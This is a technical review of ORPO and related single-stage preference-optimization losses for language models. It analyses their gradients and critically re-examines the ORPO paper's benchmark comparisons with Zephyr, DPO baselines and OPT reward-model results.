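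A larger λ is not simply better, either. It also changed which categories of MT-Bench the model did well on.

### Odds ratio or probability ratio

A simpler preference term would use the probability ratio P_w/P_l instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this could push the likelihoods of the two answers too far apart and lead to degenerate text. Training keeps reducing −log σ of the score by widening the gap between the answers, and the probability ratio needs a more extreme gap to reach the same loss because it responds less strongly to differences in likelihood than the odds ratio does. In a merged objective, the model has not yet learned the format and register of the answers, so an extreme gap could suppress tokens that it needs.

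The ORPO paper uses a simulation to show how differently the log odds ratio and the log probability ratio respond to the same likelihoods. The simulation draws 50,000 pairs of likelihoods uniformly between 0 and 1 and plots the distribution of each score. The log probability ratio is multiplied by β, as in DPO, with β set to 0.2 and to 1. The log odds ratio has the widest distribution.

The spread can be calculated without simulation. For two uniform draws, the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, for the log probability ratio and π·√(2/3), or 2.57, for the log odds ratio. Setting β to 0.2 reduces the log probability ratio's standard deviation to 0.28. The log odds ratio does have the wider distribution, as Hong and colleagues found, but much of the visual contrast comes from the choice of β. With β at about 1.8, the two standard deviations would be equal.

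Uniform draws also exaggerate the difference, because half of them are above 0.5. At likelihood P, the log-odds change 1/(1 − P) times as fast as the log-likelihood. This factor is only 1.09 to 1.7 for likelihoods between 0.08 and 0.41. The probability ratio is 1.25 both for 0.1 and 0.08 and for 0.5 and 0.4, but the odds ratio is 1.28 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second.

The practical consequence is easiest to see from how far the rejected answer must fall before σ reaches 0.9:

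| Likelihood of chosen answer | Rejected answer, odds ratio | Rejected answer, probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

The argument is therefore correct about the direction of the effect, which is substantial when the chosen answer has a likelihood of 0.5 but negligible when it is 0.1.

The odds-ratio loss is "milder" only in that it reaches a given loss with a smaller gap between the two answers. For the pair 0.5 and 0.4, it initially pushes the rejected answer down harder than a probability-ratio loss with β = 1 does. The odds-ratio loss puts a weight of 0.80 on the chosen answer and 0.67 on the rejected one, while the probability-ratio loss puts 0.44 on each.

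Hong and colleagues also compared the two ratios in an ablation, training on UltraFeedback with the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4, a likelihood of less than 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

That difference is larger than the formulas suggest. When the chosen answer has a probability of 0.3, the two stopping points in the table differ by only 0.3 in log-probability. The scale of the probability ratio might account for the rest, since a smaller β requires a much larger gap, but Hong and colleagues give no β for this run. They also compared only the likelihoods and did not test whether the model trained with the probability ratio wrote worse answers. The ablation is a reason to watch for excessive suppression, but it is weak evidence that odds are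 essential to the method.

### ASFT as binary cross-entropy

Wang, Sun and colleagues proposed Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning in *ASFT* (2024). They wanted to correct a property of losses based on the Bradley–Terry model, which tend to lower the probability of the rejected answer faster than they raise that of the chosen one. ASFT scores each answer separately:

L_ASFT = −log P_w − λ·( log σ(log odds_w) + log σ(−log odds_l) )

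The formula looks more complicated than it is. Because σ(log odds) = odds/(1 + odds) = P, and σ(−log odds) = 1 − P, it reduces to:

L_ASFT = −(1 + λ)·log P_w − λ·log(1 − P_l)

Gorbatovski and colleagues use this simplification to show that ASFT's preference term equals binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. The chosen answer is labeled 1 and the rejected answer 0, and the model's likelihood of an answer is treated as the predicted probability that its label is 1. The loss on the rejected answer is an unlikelihood penalty of the kind that inspired ORPO, applied to the whole answer at once.

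ORPO's preference term is pairwise and depends only on the odds ratio between the two answers, so it stays the same if training raises the log-odds of both by the same amount. ASFT's preference loss generally changes in that case because it is pointwise, scoring each answer separately.

ASFT's gradient puts a weight of 1 + λ on the chosen answer, however well the model already ranks the pair, and a weight of λ·P_l/(1 − P_l) on the rejected one. With λ = 1 and likelihoods of 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the weights are 2 and 0.67, close to ORPO's 1.80 and 0.67. With likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.08, they are 2 and 0.09, while ORPO's are 1.49 and 0.48. When P_l is near zero, the penalty −log(1 − P_l) barely changes with log P_l, so ASFT hardly pushes down a rejected answer that is already unlikely, and early in training it is close to plain SFT on the chosen answers.

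ASFT avoids the imbalance it was designed to correct, but that imbalance arises when a Bradley–Terry preference term is used without SFT. In ORPO with a small λ, the SFT term already dominates the update, so there is much less imbalance to correct.

### The identity that links ORPO and ASFT

Writing the odds ratio in terms of likelihoods gives σ(log OR) = P_w·(1 − P_l)/D, with the same D as in the gradient weights. Taking the negative logarithm and adding the SFT term gives an identity that Gorbatovski and colleagues prove:

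L_ORPO = L_ASFT + λ·log D

In the example of 0.5 and 0.4, ASFT's preference term is 0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204. D is 0.5, and adding its logarithm, −0.693, gives ORPO's 0.511.

D is the probability that exactly one of two independent events with probabilities P_w and P_l happens. It is at most 1, so log D is never positive and ORPO's loss is never greater than ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this inequality with the condition that P_w + P_l is at most 1. Length-normalised likelihoods can violate that condition, but the inequality holds without it.

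They also say that minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimises ORPO's, but being an upper bound on ORPO's loss does not guarantee this. Suppose a training step raises the likelihood of the preferred response from 0.5 to 0.55 and that of the rejected response from 0.4 to 0.45. ASFT's preference term falls from 1.204 to 1.196, while ORPO's rises slightly, from 0.511 to 0.512. A low ASFT loss limits how high the ORPO loss can be, but training on the two losses can lead to different compromises.

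More importantly, they infer that both preference terms already contain −log P_w, the SFT loss on the chosen answer, so the separate SFT term may be redundant. They hypothesise that training would work better with SFT as its own stage, followed by the preference term alone.

For ASFT, the algebra fully supports the premise, because removing the SFT term only reduces the weight on the chosen answer from 1 + λ to λ. The support is weaker for ORPO, because log D largely cancels the SFT component when likelihoods are low. D is then approximately P_w + P_l, so the preference loss depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two likelihoods. For example, likelihoods of 0.01 for the chosen answer and 0.0067 for the rejected one give a preference loss of 0.511, the same as likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4. ORPO's preference term can therefore be low even when the model assigns both answers very low likelihoods.

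The starting model therefore matters. A base model may need ORPO's SFT term to learn how to answer at all, but a model that has had SFT already gives good answers a reasonable likelihood, so the preference term alone might be enough. The identity makes the two-stage version plausible but cannot show that it is better.

### β compared with λ

In its original form ORPO has no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues add one to make the loss comparable with DPO:

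L_OR^β = −log σ( β·log OR )

The original loss is the case β = 1. The gradient becomes −β·h/(1 + OR^β), so for a single pair, β changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Across a dataset, β also changes how much attention each pair receives. Take one pair with an odds ratio of 1.5 and another with an odds ratio of 9, which the model already ranks clearly. The ratio between their values of 1/(1 + OR^β) is:

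- 1.1 to 1 with β = 0.1
- 4 to 1 with β = 1
- 25 to 1 with β = 2

With a small β, training keeps widening the gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while a large β concentrates training on the others. The weight λ multiplies the preference loss of every pair equally, so it cannot shift training between pairs and only sets the balance with the SFT term. In an alignment-only loss, λ would just scale the whole loss. The Adam optimiser, which Gorbatovski and colleagues used, largely cancels such scaling because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. In a merged objective, lowering β also weakens the preference term relative to SFT, so a developer may have to raise λ to compensate.

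ASFT accepts a β in the same way, inside each of its two logistic functions. Its gradient is:

∇L_ASFT-pref^β = −β·[ (1 − σ(β·r_w))·∇r_w − σ(β·r_l)·∇r_l ]

where r_w and r_l are the log-odds of the two answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the last term, but differentiating their loss gives a minus. As β approaches zero, both logistic functions approach one half, and the update points in the same direction as ORPO's.

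In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues stated this as a theorem. They also proved that, for losses with a reference model, the gradients of five DPO variants align with DPO's as β approaches zero. They inferred that methods within each family should perform similarly when β is small. These theorems do not appear in the main text of the 2026 version. The theorems describe the limit at zero, but developers train with a nonzero β, often one at which the methods still differ.

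### Other losses that combine the stages

Four other methods arguably merge SFT with preference learning. Their losses need different kinds of data, and only some replace the SFT stage.

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds an SFT term to a DPO-like loss without a reference model. Its developers designed it for machine translation and applied it to an already fine-tuned translation model. Triple Preference Optimization (TPO), from Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, uses a similar loss but applies the SFT term to a third, "gold" answer. A developer can then train a model to imitate an expert's text while it learns preferences from a pair of weaker answers.

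Unified Language Model Alignment (ULMA), from Cai, Song and colleagues, trains on single answers labelled good or bad, so it does not need pairs. Intuitive Fine-Tuning (IFT), from Hua, Qi and colleagues, uses no preference labels. It modifies SFT by mixing the model's own predictions into the context it uses to predict the next token, so that training is more like generation.

| Method | Loss | Training data | Reference model | Meant for a base model? |
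|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −log P_w − λ·log σ(log OR) | Pairs | No | Yes |
| ASFT | −(1 + λ)·log P_w − λ·log(1 − P_l) | Pairs | No | Yes |
| CPO | −log π_w − log σ(β·log π_w − β·log π_l) | Pairs | No | No, a fine-tuned translator |
| TPO | −α·log π_gold − log σ(β·log π_w − β·log π_l) | Pairs plus a gold answer | No | Yes |
| ULMA | SFT loss on good answers plus a pointwise DPO-style loss | Single labelled answers | Yes | Yes, as a single step |
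| IFT | SFT loss with the model's predictions mixed into its input | Good answers only | No | Yes |

In the table, π_w, π_l and π_gold are probabilities of whole answers, without length normalisation, and α is the weight of TPO's SFT term.

CPO followed an earlier fine-tuning stage, so its results cannot show that developers can skip SFT. IFT replaces both SFT and preference optimization, but it has no preference term, so it tests a different idea from ORPO.

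CPO and TPO do not normalise log-likelihoods by length, which has a large effect on long answers. Take two answers of 300 tokens with per-token likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4. Their difference in log π is 300 × 0.223, or about 67. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the preference gradient, σ(−6.7), is about 0.001. ORPO's corresponding weight, δ, is 0.4. CPO's preference term would therefore do little more to separate the two answers, while ORPO's would continue to widen the gap. If the answers differ in length, the unnormalised score can also favour the shorter one because it has fewer tokens.

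### Predictions and open questions

The formulas imply three testable predictions. ORPO with λ = 0.1 should follow the same path as SFT on the chosen answers for much of training. Replacing its odds ratio with a probability ratio should make little difference at low likelihoods, provided the developer adjusts the scale. At the same λ, ASFT should separate the two answers less than ORPO does when both are unlikely.

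A preference term that has little weight compared with the SFT term in a single step can still affect the final model. As the model learns to reproduce the chosen answers, the average SFT gradient shrinks towards zero, and the preference term can then determine which of several similar models training produces. A fair test of the preference term therefore compares ORPO with SFT on the same chosen answers, with both runs well tuned.

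ORPO also has no derivation that identifies its best possible model. DPO's loss follows from an explicit trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the odds score has no comparable derivation from a reinforcement-learning objective, and they justify including it by its practical results.

The formulas also can't show whether one learning rate suits both SFT and preference optimization. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched rates from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ for training from a base model, but only up to 1 × 10⁻⁶, at least six times lower, for preference training after SFT. A two-stage pipeline can use a high rate to teach the format and a low one to refine preferences. In a merged run, both terms share one schedule, and λ changes only their relative weight. Whether this lowers quality, or whether learning both at once compensates for it,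 depends on the model and the data.

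## ORPO's own experiments

Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train the base models Phi-2 (a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters), Meta's Llama-2 7B, and Mistral 7B, and scored them on public benchmarks. They also trained much smaller OPT models with either ORPO or one of three other methods, and used a reward model to choose between the models' answers.

The claim that one stage can replace two depends mostly on benchmark scores. The Mistral models scored highest, but the team compared them with Zephyr instead of training a two-stage Mistral model on the same data.

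### Training settings

All three larger models trained only on UltraFeedback, each with a different λ:

| Base model | λ | Main comparison | Who trained the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.25 | SFT, then DPO | Hong and colleagues |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.2 | Llama-2 Chat (RLHF) | Meta |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.1 | Zephyr (SFT, then DPO) | Hugging Face |

ORPO's learning rate warmed up to a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and then decayed. Hong and colleagues dropped prompts longer than 1,024 tokens and truncated each UltraFeedback example at 2,048 tokens.

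According to the ORPO paper's appendix, the only hyperparameters that had to be set were the learning rate and the number of epochs. But λ is also a hyperparameter, and the paper does not explain why its value differs between the models. If the researchers chose λ using benchmark scores, those scores are slightly too favourable. That could matter for a lead of one point, though hardly for a lead of five.

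### AlpacaEval

Win rates are percentages, with standard errors in parentheses. The scores for Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr come from the official leaderboard. Zephyr-β is the model described in the Zephyr paper, and Zephyr-α is an earlier release.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | AlpacaEval 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 0.11 (0.06) | 48.37 (1.77) |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.78 (0.22) | 50.63 (1.77) |
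| Phi-2, ORPO | 6.35 (0.74) | 71.80 (1.59) |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 4.96 (0.67) | 71.34 (1.59) |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 7.70 (0.83) | 81.09 (1.38) |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 9.44 (0.85) | 81.26 (1.37) |
| Zephyr-α | 8.35 (0.87) | 85.76 (1.23) |
| Zephyr-β | 10.99 (0.96) | 90.60 (1.03) |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 11.33 (0.97) | 87.92 (1.14) |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 12.20 (0.98) | 91.41 (1.15) |

In each family, the best ORPO model has the highest score on both versions. To see which leads could be due to chance, we can divide each lead by its standard error, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. This assumes the two scores are independent. A value above about 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

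| Comparison | AlpacaEval 2: lead | In standard errors | AlpacaEval 1: lead | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 ORPO over Phi-2 DPO | 5.57 | 7.2 | 21.17 | 8.9 |
| Llama-2 ORPO over Llama-2 Chat 7B | 4.48 | 4.1 | 9.92 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2 ORPO over Llama-2 Chat 13B | 1.74 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α over Zephyr-α | 2.98 | 2.3 | 2.16 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α over Zephyr-β | 0.34 | 0.25 | −2.68 | −1.7 |
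| Mistral-ORPO-β over Zephyr-β | 1.21 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

ORPO's leads over the Phi-2 DPO model and the smaller Llama-2 Chat model are far too large to be sampling error. Its leads over Zephyr-β could easily be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 1, Mistral-ORPO-α scored lower than Zephyr-β.

### The comparison with Zephyr

Because all the models answered the same instructions, treating their results as independent probably overstates the error. The correlation between two models' results across the instructions would have to be at least 0.8 for the 1.21-point lead to be significant, and at least 0.98 for the 0.34-point lead. Correlations that high are unlikely for two models with different training. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, which is impossible to estimate from one model per method.

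The AlpacaEval scores therefore support the claim that the Mistral-ORPO models are about as good as Zephyr-β, but not the stronger claim in the abstract of the conference version that ORPO surpasses it.

A tie could still count in ORPO's favour, because ORPO used less data. Zephyr was trained on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues and then on UltraFeedback, while the ORPO models were trained on only about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Hong's *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, a summary on the first author's website, says Zephyr used 270,000 conversations in total and stresses that ORPO matched it with far fewer.

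But this difference does not isolate the effect of the method. Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment with fractions of UltraChat suggests that a two-stage pipeline might also have needed much less SFT data. Zephyr's developers did not try to find the smallest amount that worked. Training a two-stage Mistral model on UltraFeedback alone would have tested data efficiency directly.

Mistral-ORPO-β also had the advantage of training on Argilla's cleaned version of UltraFeedback, so its lead over Zephyr-β may come partly from the data. Mistral-ORPO-α is a closer match to Zephyr-β because it used the original pairs, and its lead is smaller. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference between their two models to data quality. That difference is 3.49 points on AlpacaEval 1, or about 2.2 standard errors, but only 0.87 points on AlpacaEval 2, or about 0.6 standard errors.

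The scores are raw win rates, so longer answers could have raised them. The paper gives no answer lengths. The March 2024 version has an appendix, labelled a verbosity assessment, with ten prompts that ask for short or long answers, but it reports no results. The conference version drops the appendix. KAIST AI, the team's research group, lists a length-controlled win rate of 14.7 per cent for Mistral-ORPO-β in its code repository, but no figure for Zephyr.

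Two sample comparisons in the paper show how length can matter, though two examples prove nothing about the whole benchmark. One AlpacaEval instruction asks for a brief description of the children's book *Matilda*. The ORPO model wrote one short paragraph and the opponent wrote four. The judge preferred the opponent's answer, even though it fitted the request for brevity less well. The other instruction asks what the model thinks of ChatGPT, and there the ORPO model gave the longer answer and won.

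### MT-Bench

The conference version compares the models on both turns of MT-Bench:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 6.41 | 6.13 | 6.27 |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 7.06 | 6.24 | 6.65 |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 6.99 | 6.73 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 7.49 | 6.96 | 7.23 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 7.64 | 7.00 | 7.32 |
| Zephyr-β | 7.68 | 6.98 | 7.33 |

Mistral-ORPO-β and Zephyr-β score about the same. Mistral-ORPO-α is only 0.1 below Zephyr-β, a gap that could easily be chance on 80 questions. The model card, KAIST AI's *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*, gives Zephyr-β 7.34, a difference too small to matter.

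The ORPO models were trained on UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations, while Zephyr's SFT stage used dialogues with several turns. The ORPO models still answered the second-turn questions as well as Zephyr did, so this benchmark shows no harm from leaving out multi-turn training. But it has only one follow-up per question, so it is weak evidence about longer conversations.

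Mistral-ORPO-β was comparable to GPT-3.5 on questions that call for descriptive answers, but weaker in coding and mathematics. Hong and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback contains too little training data for those two skills.

The team also ran MT-Bench with Google's Gemini-Pro as the judge, a useful check because GPT-4, the usual judge, also rated the training data. Hong's summary reports 7.60 for Mistral-ORPO, 7.40 for Zephyr-β, 7.36 for Claude v1 and 7.23 for GPT-3.5. Mistral-ORPO's 0.2-point lead over Zephyr-β is within the likely sampling error.

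### IFEval

Hong and colleagues report all four IFEval accuracies for their two Mistral models, without a DPO model for comparison. KAIST AI supplies one in the code repository, where a table sets the ORPO models beside Zephyr-β and two larger models (all figures in per cent):

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
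| Mistral-ORPO-α | 50.09 | 50.83 | 59.95 | 61.63 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 52.87 | 55.64 | 63.55 | 66.19 |
| Zephyr-β | 42.33 | 45.47 | 54.92 | 57.67 |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 44.36 | 53.42 | 54.68 | 63.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 52.13 | 57.12 | 63.43 | 68.23 |

This is ORPO's clearest advantage over Zephyr. On the strict prompt-level score, Mistral-ORPO-α leads by 7.8 points and Mistral-ORPO-β by 10.5. If the results are independent, these leads are about 2.6 and 3.5 standard errors. A program checks the answers, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the leads.

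The comparison is weak because the scores come from different sources. The team measured its own models with a standard evaluation tool and applied their chat template, but took the scores for the other three models from a post on Twitter. If those tests used no template, or the wrong one, Zephyr's score could be too low. Testing both models with the same set-up would settle this. Even then, the difference could come from the training data, since Zephyr's UltraChat stage may have made it worse at following exact constraints.

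The choice of measure also affects how strong the result looks. The abstract of the March 2024 version gives 66.19 per cent for Mistral-ORPO-β and correctly labels it as instruction-level loose accuracy, the most lenient of the four measures. The same model scores 52.87 per cent on prompt-level strict accuracy.

### Four multiple-choice tests

The conference version adds four tests of knowledge and reasoning, to check that a smaller training set had not weakened the ORPO model in these areas. ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in Winogrande it must identify what an ambiguous word refers to.

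| Test | Mistral-ORPO-β | Zephyr-β |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| MMLU | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| HellaSwag | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Winogrande | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| Average | 71.2 | 71.3 |

Hong and colleagues reasonably describe the two models as on par. Both started from Mistral 7B, and pretraining gives a model most of what these tests measure, so similar scores were likely whichever method the developers used. The result rules out serious damage from ORPO, but it doesn't show much about how well the ORPO model answers in conversation.

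### The DPO baselines

Phi-2 is the only larger base model for which Hong and colleagues report benchmark scores for both ORPO and DPO models they trained themselves. On AlpacaEval 2, the ORPO model scored 6.35 per cent and the DPO model 0.78 per cent, which is ORPO's largest relative lead over a DPO model in the paper. How strongly this result supports ORPO depends on how well they trained the DPO model.

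The ORPO paper first trained the two-stage model with SFT on the chosen answers for one epoch, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. It then ran DPO for up to three epochs, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss.

The DPO baselines used a standard β but a high learning rate. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64 by default, according to HackerNoon's *DPO hyperparameters and implementation details*, a repost of their appendix. The DPO learning rate was half the SFT rate in these baselines, but one-fortieth of it in Zephyr.

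The choice of checkpoint may also have lowered the baseline's scores. Evaluation loss usually rose in the third epoch, so the team mostly kept the model from the first or second. Zephyr had scored best on chat after three epochs despite overfitting, so a low evaluation loss doesn't reliably identify the best chat model. At a learning rate this high, though, a third epoch might have made the model worse.

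The SFT stage produced a weak model. After SFT alone, Phi-2 scored 0.11 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, equivalent to less than one win in 805 comparisons. DPO started from that model and added only 2.26 points on AlpacaEval 1, less than one standard error.

ORPO's large lead over plain SFT is hard to attribute to the preference term alone. With λ at 0.25 and likelihoods of 0.5 (chosen) and 0.4 (rejected), an ORPO step puts a weight of 1.20 on the chosen answer and 0.17 on the rejected one. Most of the training signal is therefore the same as in SFT on the same answers. But the SFT model trained for one epoch, while the ORPO model trained for up to ten. Some of the gap could come from longer training, and training the SFT model for the same number of epochs would have shown how much.

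Hong and colleagues report that when they trained Llama-2 7B with the two-stage pipeline, the SFT and DPO models both produced outputs that "could not be evaluated". They take this as support for ORPO, which they say can learn the format and the preferences quickly from limited data.

A fault in the baseline is at least as likely. Other teams have had no such trouble with SFT on models of this size. Gorbatovski and colleagues got a usable Llama 3.1 8B from about 20,000 dialogues, roughly a third as many examples as here. An error in the chat template or in the marker that ends an answer could make a model's output impossible to grade, but the paper does not describe what was wrong with the output.

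The paper's diversity experiment makes the failure harder to understand. It includes scores for the same kind of Llama-2 model, trained with SFT and then DPO, based on its answers to 160 AlpacaEval instructions. The paper does not explain why a judge could not compare those answers with the opponent's.

The high learning rate, the single epoch of SFT and the failed Llama-2 runs suggest that these baselines were weaker than a careful two-stage pipeline would have been. ORPO beat this particular DPO model by a wide margin on Phi-2, but that is poor evidence that ORPO beats DPO in general.

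### One epoch or ten

According to the caption of the paper's main chart, the Mistral-ORPO models surpassed Zephyr-β after a single epoch on UltraFeedback, but the appendix lists 10 epochs of ORPO training. The number of epochs matters for the claim of data efficiency. Zephyr's training processed about 383,000 examples (200,000 dialogues once and 61,000 pairs three times). ORPO would process 61,000 pairs in one epoch, but 610,000 in ten.

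The two statements are compatible if they refer to different models. According to the appendix, the team selected the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for the OPT models, Phi-2 and Llama-2. That passage does not mention Mistral, so the ten epochs may apply only to the other models.

The training plots also suggest about one pass through the data rather than ten. In the experiment that compared values of λ on Mistral 7B, the plots end at about 4,000 steps. One pass through 61,000 pairs takes about 3,800 steps with a batch size of 16, or four pairs on each of the four GPUs the team used for models of this size. Ten passes in 4,000 steps would require a batch size of about 150. This is only an estimate because the paper does not give the batch size for these runs.

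Neither the front page of KAIST AI's code repository nor its model card gives the number of epochs. The most plausible reading is that Mistral was trained for one epoch and the other models for up to ten. If so, the data-efficiency claim holds for Mistral-ORPO against Zephyr, but the ORPO versions of Phi-2 and Llama-2 may have had far more training than their SFT baselines.

### Reward-model comparisons with OPT

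The experiments with OPT come closest to a controlled comparison. Hong and colleagues trained models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and, separately, on UltraFeedback. They compared ORPO with SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF). Every method started from the same base models and used the same preference data.

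For each dataset, they also trained an OPT-1.3B reward model on the preference pairs. Each language model answered the test prompts at a temperature of 1.0, and the win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model gave ORPO's answer the higher score. The figures are averages over three rounds:

| Dataset and model | ORPO against SFT | ORPO against DPO | ORPO against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
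| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison. It lost to DPO at the smallest size, was about level with it at 350 million parameters and beat it at 1.3 billion. The standard deviations between rounds are at most 1.07 points, so the reward model's preferences are stable. The rounds appear to repeat the sampling of answers, not the training. If so, these deviations understate how much the result might change with retrained models.

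Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO's advantage over DPO grows with model size, and they cite the Phi-2 result as a continuation of the trend. Three sizes with one comparison each are weak evidence of a trend, even if it appears in both datasets. The learning rate could also explain the pattern. The team used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO at every size, and larger models usually need lower rates. A rate that suited the 125-million-parameter model could have been too high for the larger ones, which would make DPO look worse as size increased.

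The comparison with PPO has a different problem, which is that PPO trained against a 350-million-parameter reward model, while the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. Answers that the smaller model scored highly did not necessarily get high scores from the larger one. The ORPO paper partly attributes PPO's low scores to this mismatch.

A reward model's scores also capture less than a person's judgment would. The model was trained on the same kind of preference pairs as the models it scored, so it can have the same biases. If it gives higher scores to long answers, or to a phrase that often appears in chosen ones, a method that learns the same bias more thoroughly will win more often. The paper reports no human evaluation of these results.

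### Why the HH-RLHF result says little about harmlessness

There are several reasons to doubt that ORPO's 70.9 per cent win rate over DPO on HH-RLHF shows that it makes models safer. The result may seem relevant to safety because the paper gives the risk of harmful outputs as one reason for preference training, and HH-RLHF is the only dataset in its experiments with human judgements of harmlessness.

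HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness pairs with harmlessness pairs, in which the chosen answer may be a refusal. A single reward model trained on both gives each answer one score. Hong and colleagues do not split the win rates by prompt type, so ORPO's lead could come entirely from the helpfulness prompts. The ORPO-trained model could even have become more likely to answer harmful requests, if the gain on the other prompts was large enough.

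The win rate is also relative, since it measures how often the reward model scored one answer above another, and both may be harmful. The paper does not report how often the reward model agreed with people on harmlessness, or any test that counts harmful answers.

The result does not apply to the released Mistral-ORPO models, which were trained on UltraFeedback, not HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback's ratings cover qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. None of the paper's benchmarks measures whether the models refuse dangerous requests.

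### The effect of λ on answers

Hong and colleagues used MT-Bench to compare Mistral models trained with λ at 0.1 and at 1.0. The model with the larger λ did worse in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions usually have one correct answer, but better in science, the humanities and roleplay, where questions are more open-ended.

They think this is over-adaptation, in which a wide margin between the two answers in each pair ties the model too closely to the chosen answers. That would help with open-ended writing and hurt on questions with a fixed answer. But this does not fit easily with their own measurements, in which the chosen answers became less likely at λ = 1.0. A model that had adapted too closely to those answers should give them a higher likelihood. The measurements would fit better if the damage came from lowering the likelihood of the rejected answers too much, since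 the rejected answers share many correct facts and calculation steps with the chosen ones.

The differences may also be partly noise. Each category has ten questions, with two grades per question. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as in the earlier illustration, the standard error of the difference between two models in one category is about 0.8 points. The paper shows the category scores only in a chart and gives no MT-Bench result for λ = 0.5.

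The ablation suggests that a developer who wants accurate answers should start with a small λ. It also shows that a single benchmark average can hide a change in what the model does well. The team tested no value below 0.1 on Mistral, so the ablation does not show that 0.1 is best. It also lacks a run with λ at zero, which would have been plain SFT, the comparison needed to show what the preference term contributes.

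### Diversity of answers

Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike. To measure this, Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval instructions and used Gemini-Pro to turn each answer into a vector that represents its content. They calculated the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when the answers are more diverse.

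They report two averages. The first compares answers to the same instruction, and the second compares answers to different instructions.

| Model | Similarity, same instruction | Similarity, different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8012 | 0.6019 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.8909 | 0.5173 |
| Llama-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8889 | 0.5658 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.9008 | 0.5091 |

The formula in the paper cannot have produced these numbers, because it gives a quarter of the average similarity and so can never exceed 0.25. The figures are presumably ordinary averages.

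The ORPO models gave less varied answers when they answered one instruction several times, and more distinct answers to different instructions. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO puts high probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to the instruction.

The weak baselines could also explain the difference. The Phi-2 DPO model won almost no comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the Llama-2 DPO model produced answers that the team could not evaluate. A model that often rambles or breaks down will give inconsistent answers to the same instruction, and its failures on different instructions may resemble one another. Both effects would produce the pattern in the table. Longer training could also have made the ORPO models more consistent. Linking the difference to the loss function would require a comparison with a working DPO model.

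### How the claims changed between versions

The AlpacaEval scores are the same in both versions of the paper. The conference version of November 2024 changes what surrounds them:

| | March 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models named in the abstract as surpassed | None, only "more than 7B and 13B parameters" | Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr |
| IFEval | In the abstract | In an appendix |
| Zephyr-β's MT-Bench score | Absent | 7.33 |
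| ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande | Absent | Added |
| Training time against DPO | No measurement | Added |

The new MT-Bench table is less favourable to ORPO than the new abstract suggests. The abstract cites a score of 7.32 to support the claim that ORPO surpasses models including Zephyr, but the table gives Zephyr-β 7.33. The table's caption is more accurate, saying that Mistral-ORPO-β "surpasses or is on par with" models trained on more data.

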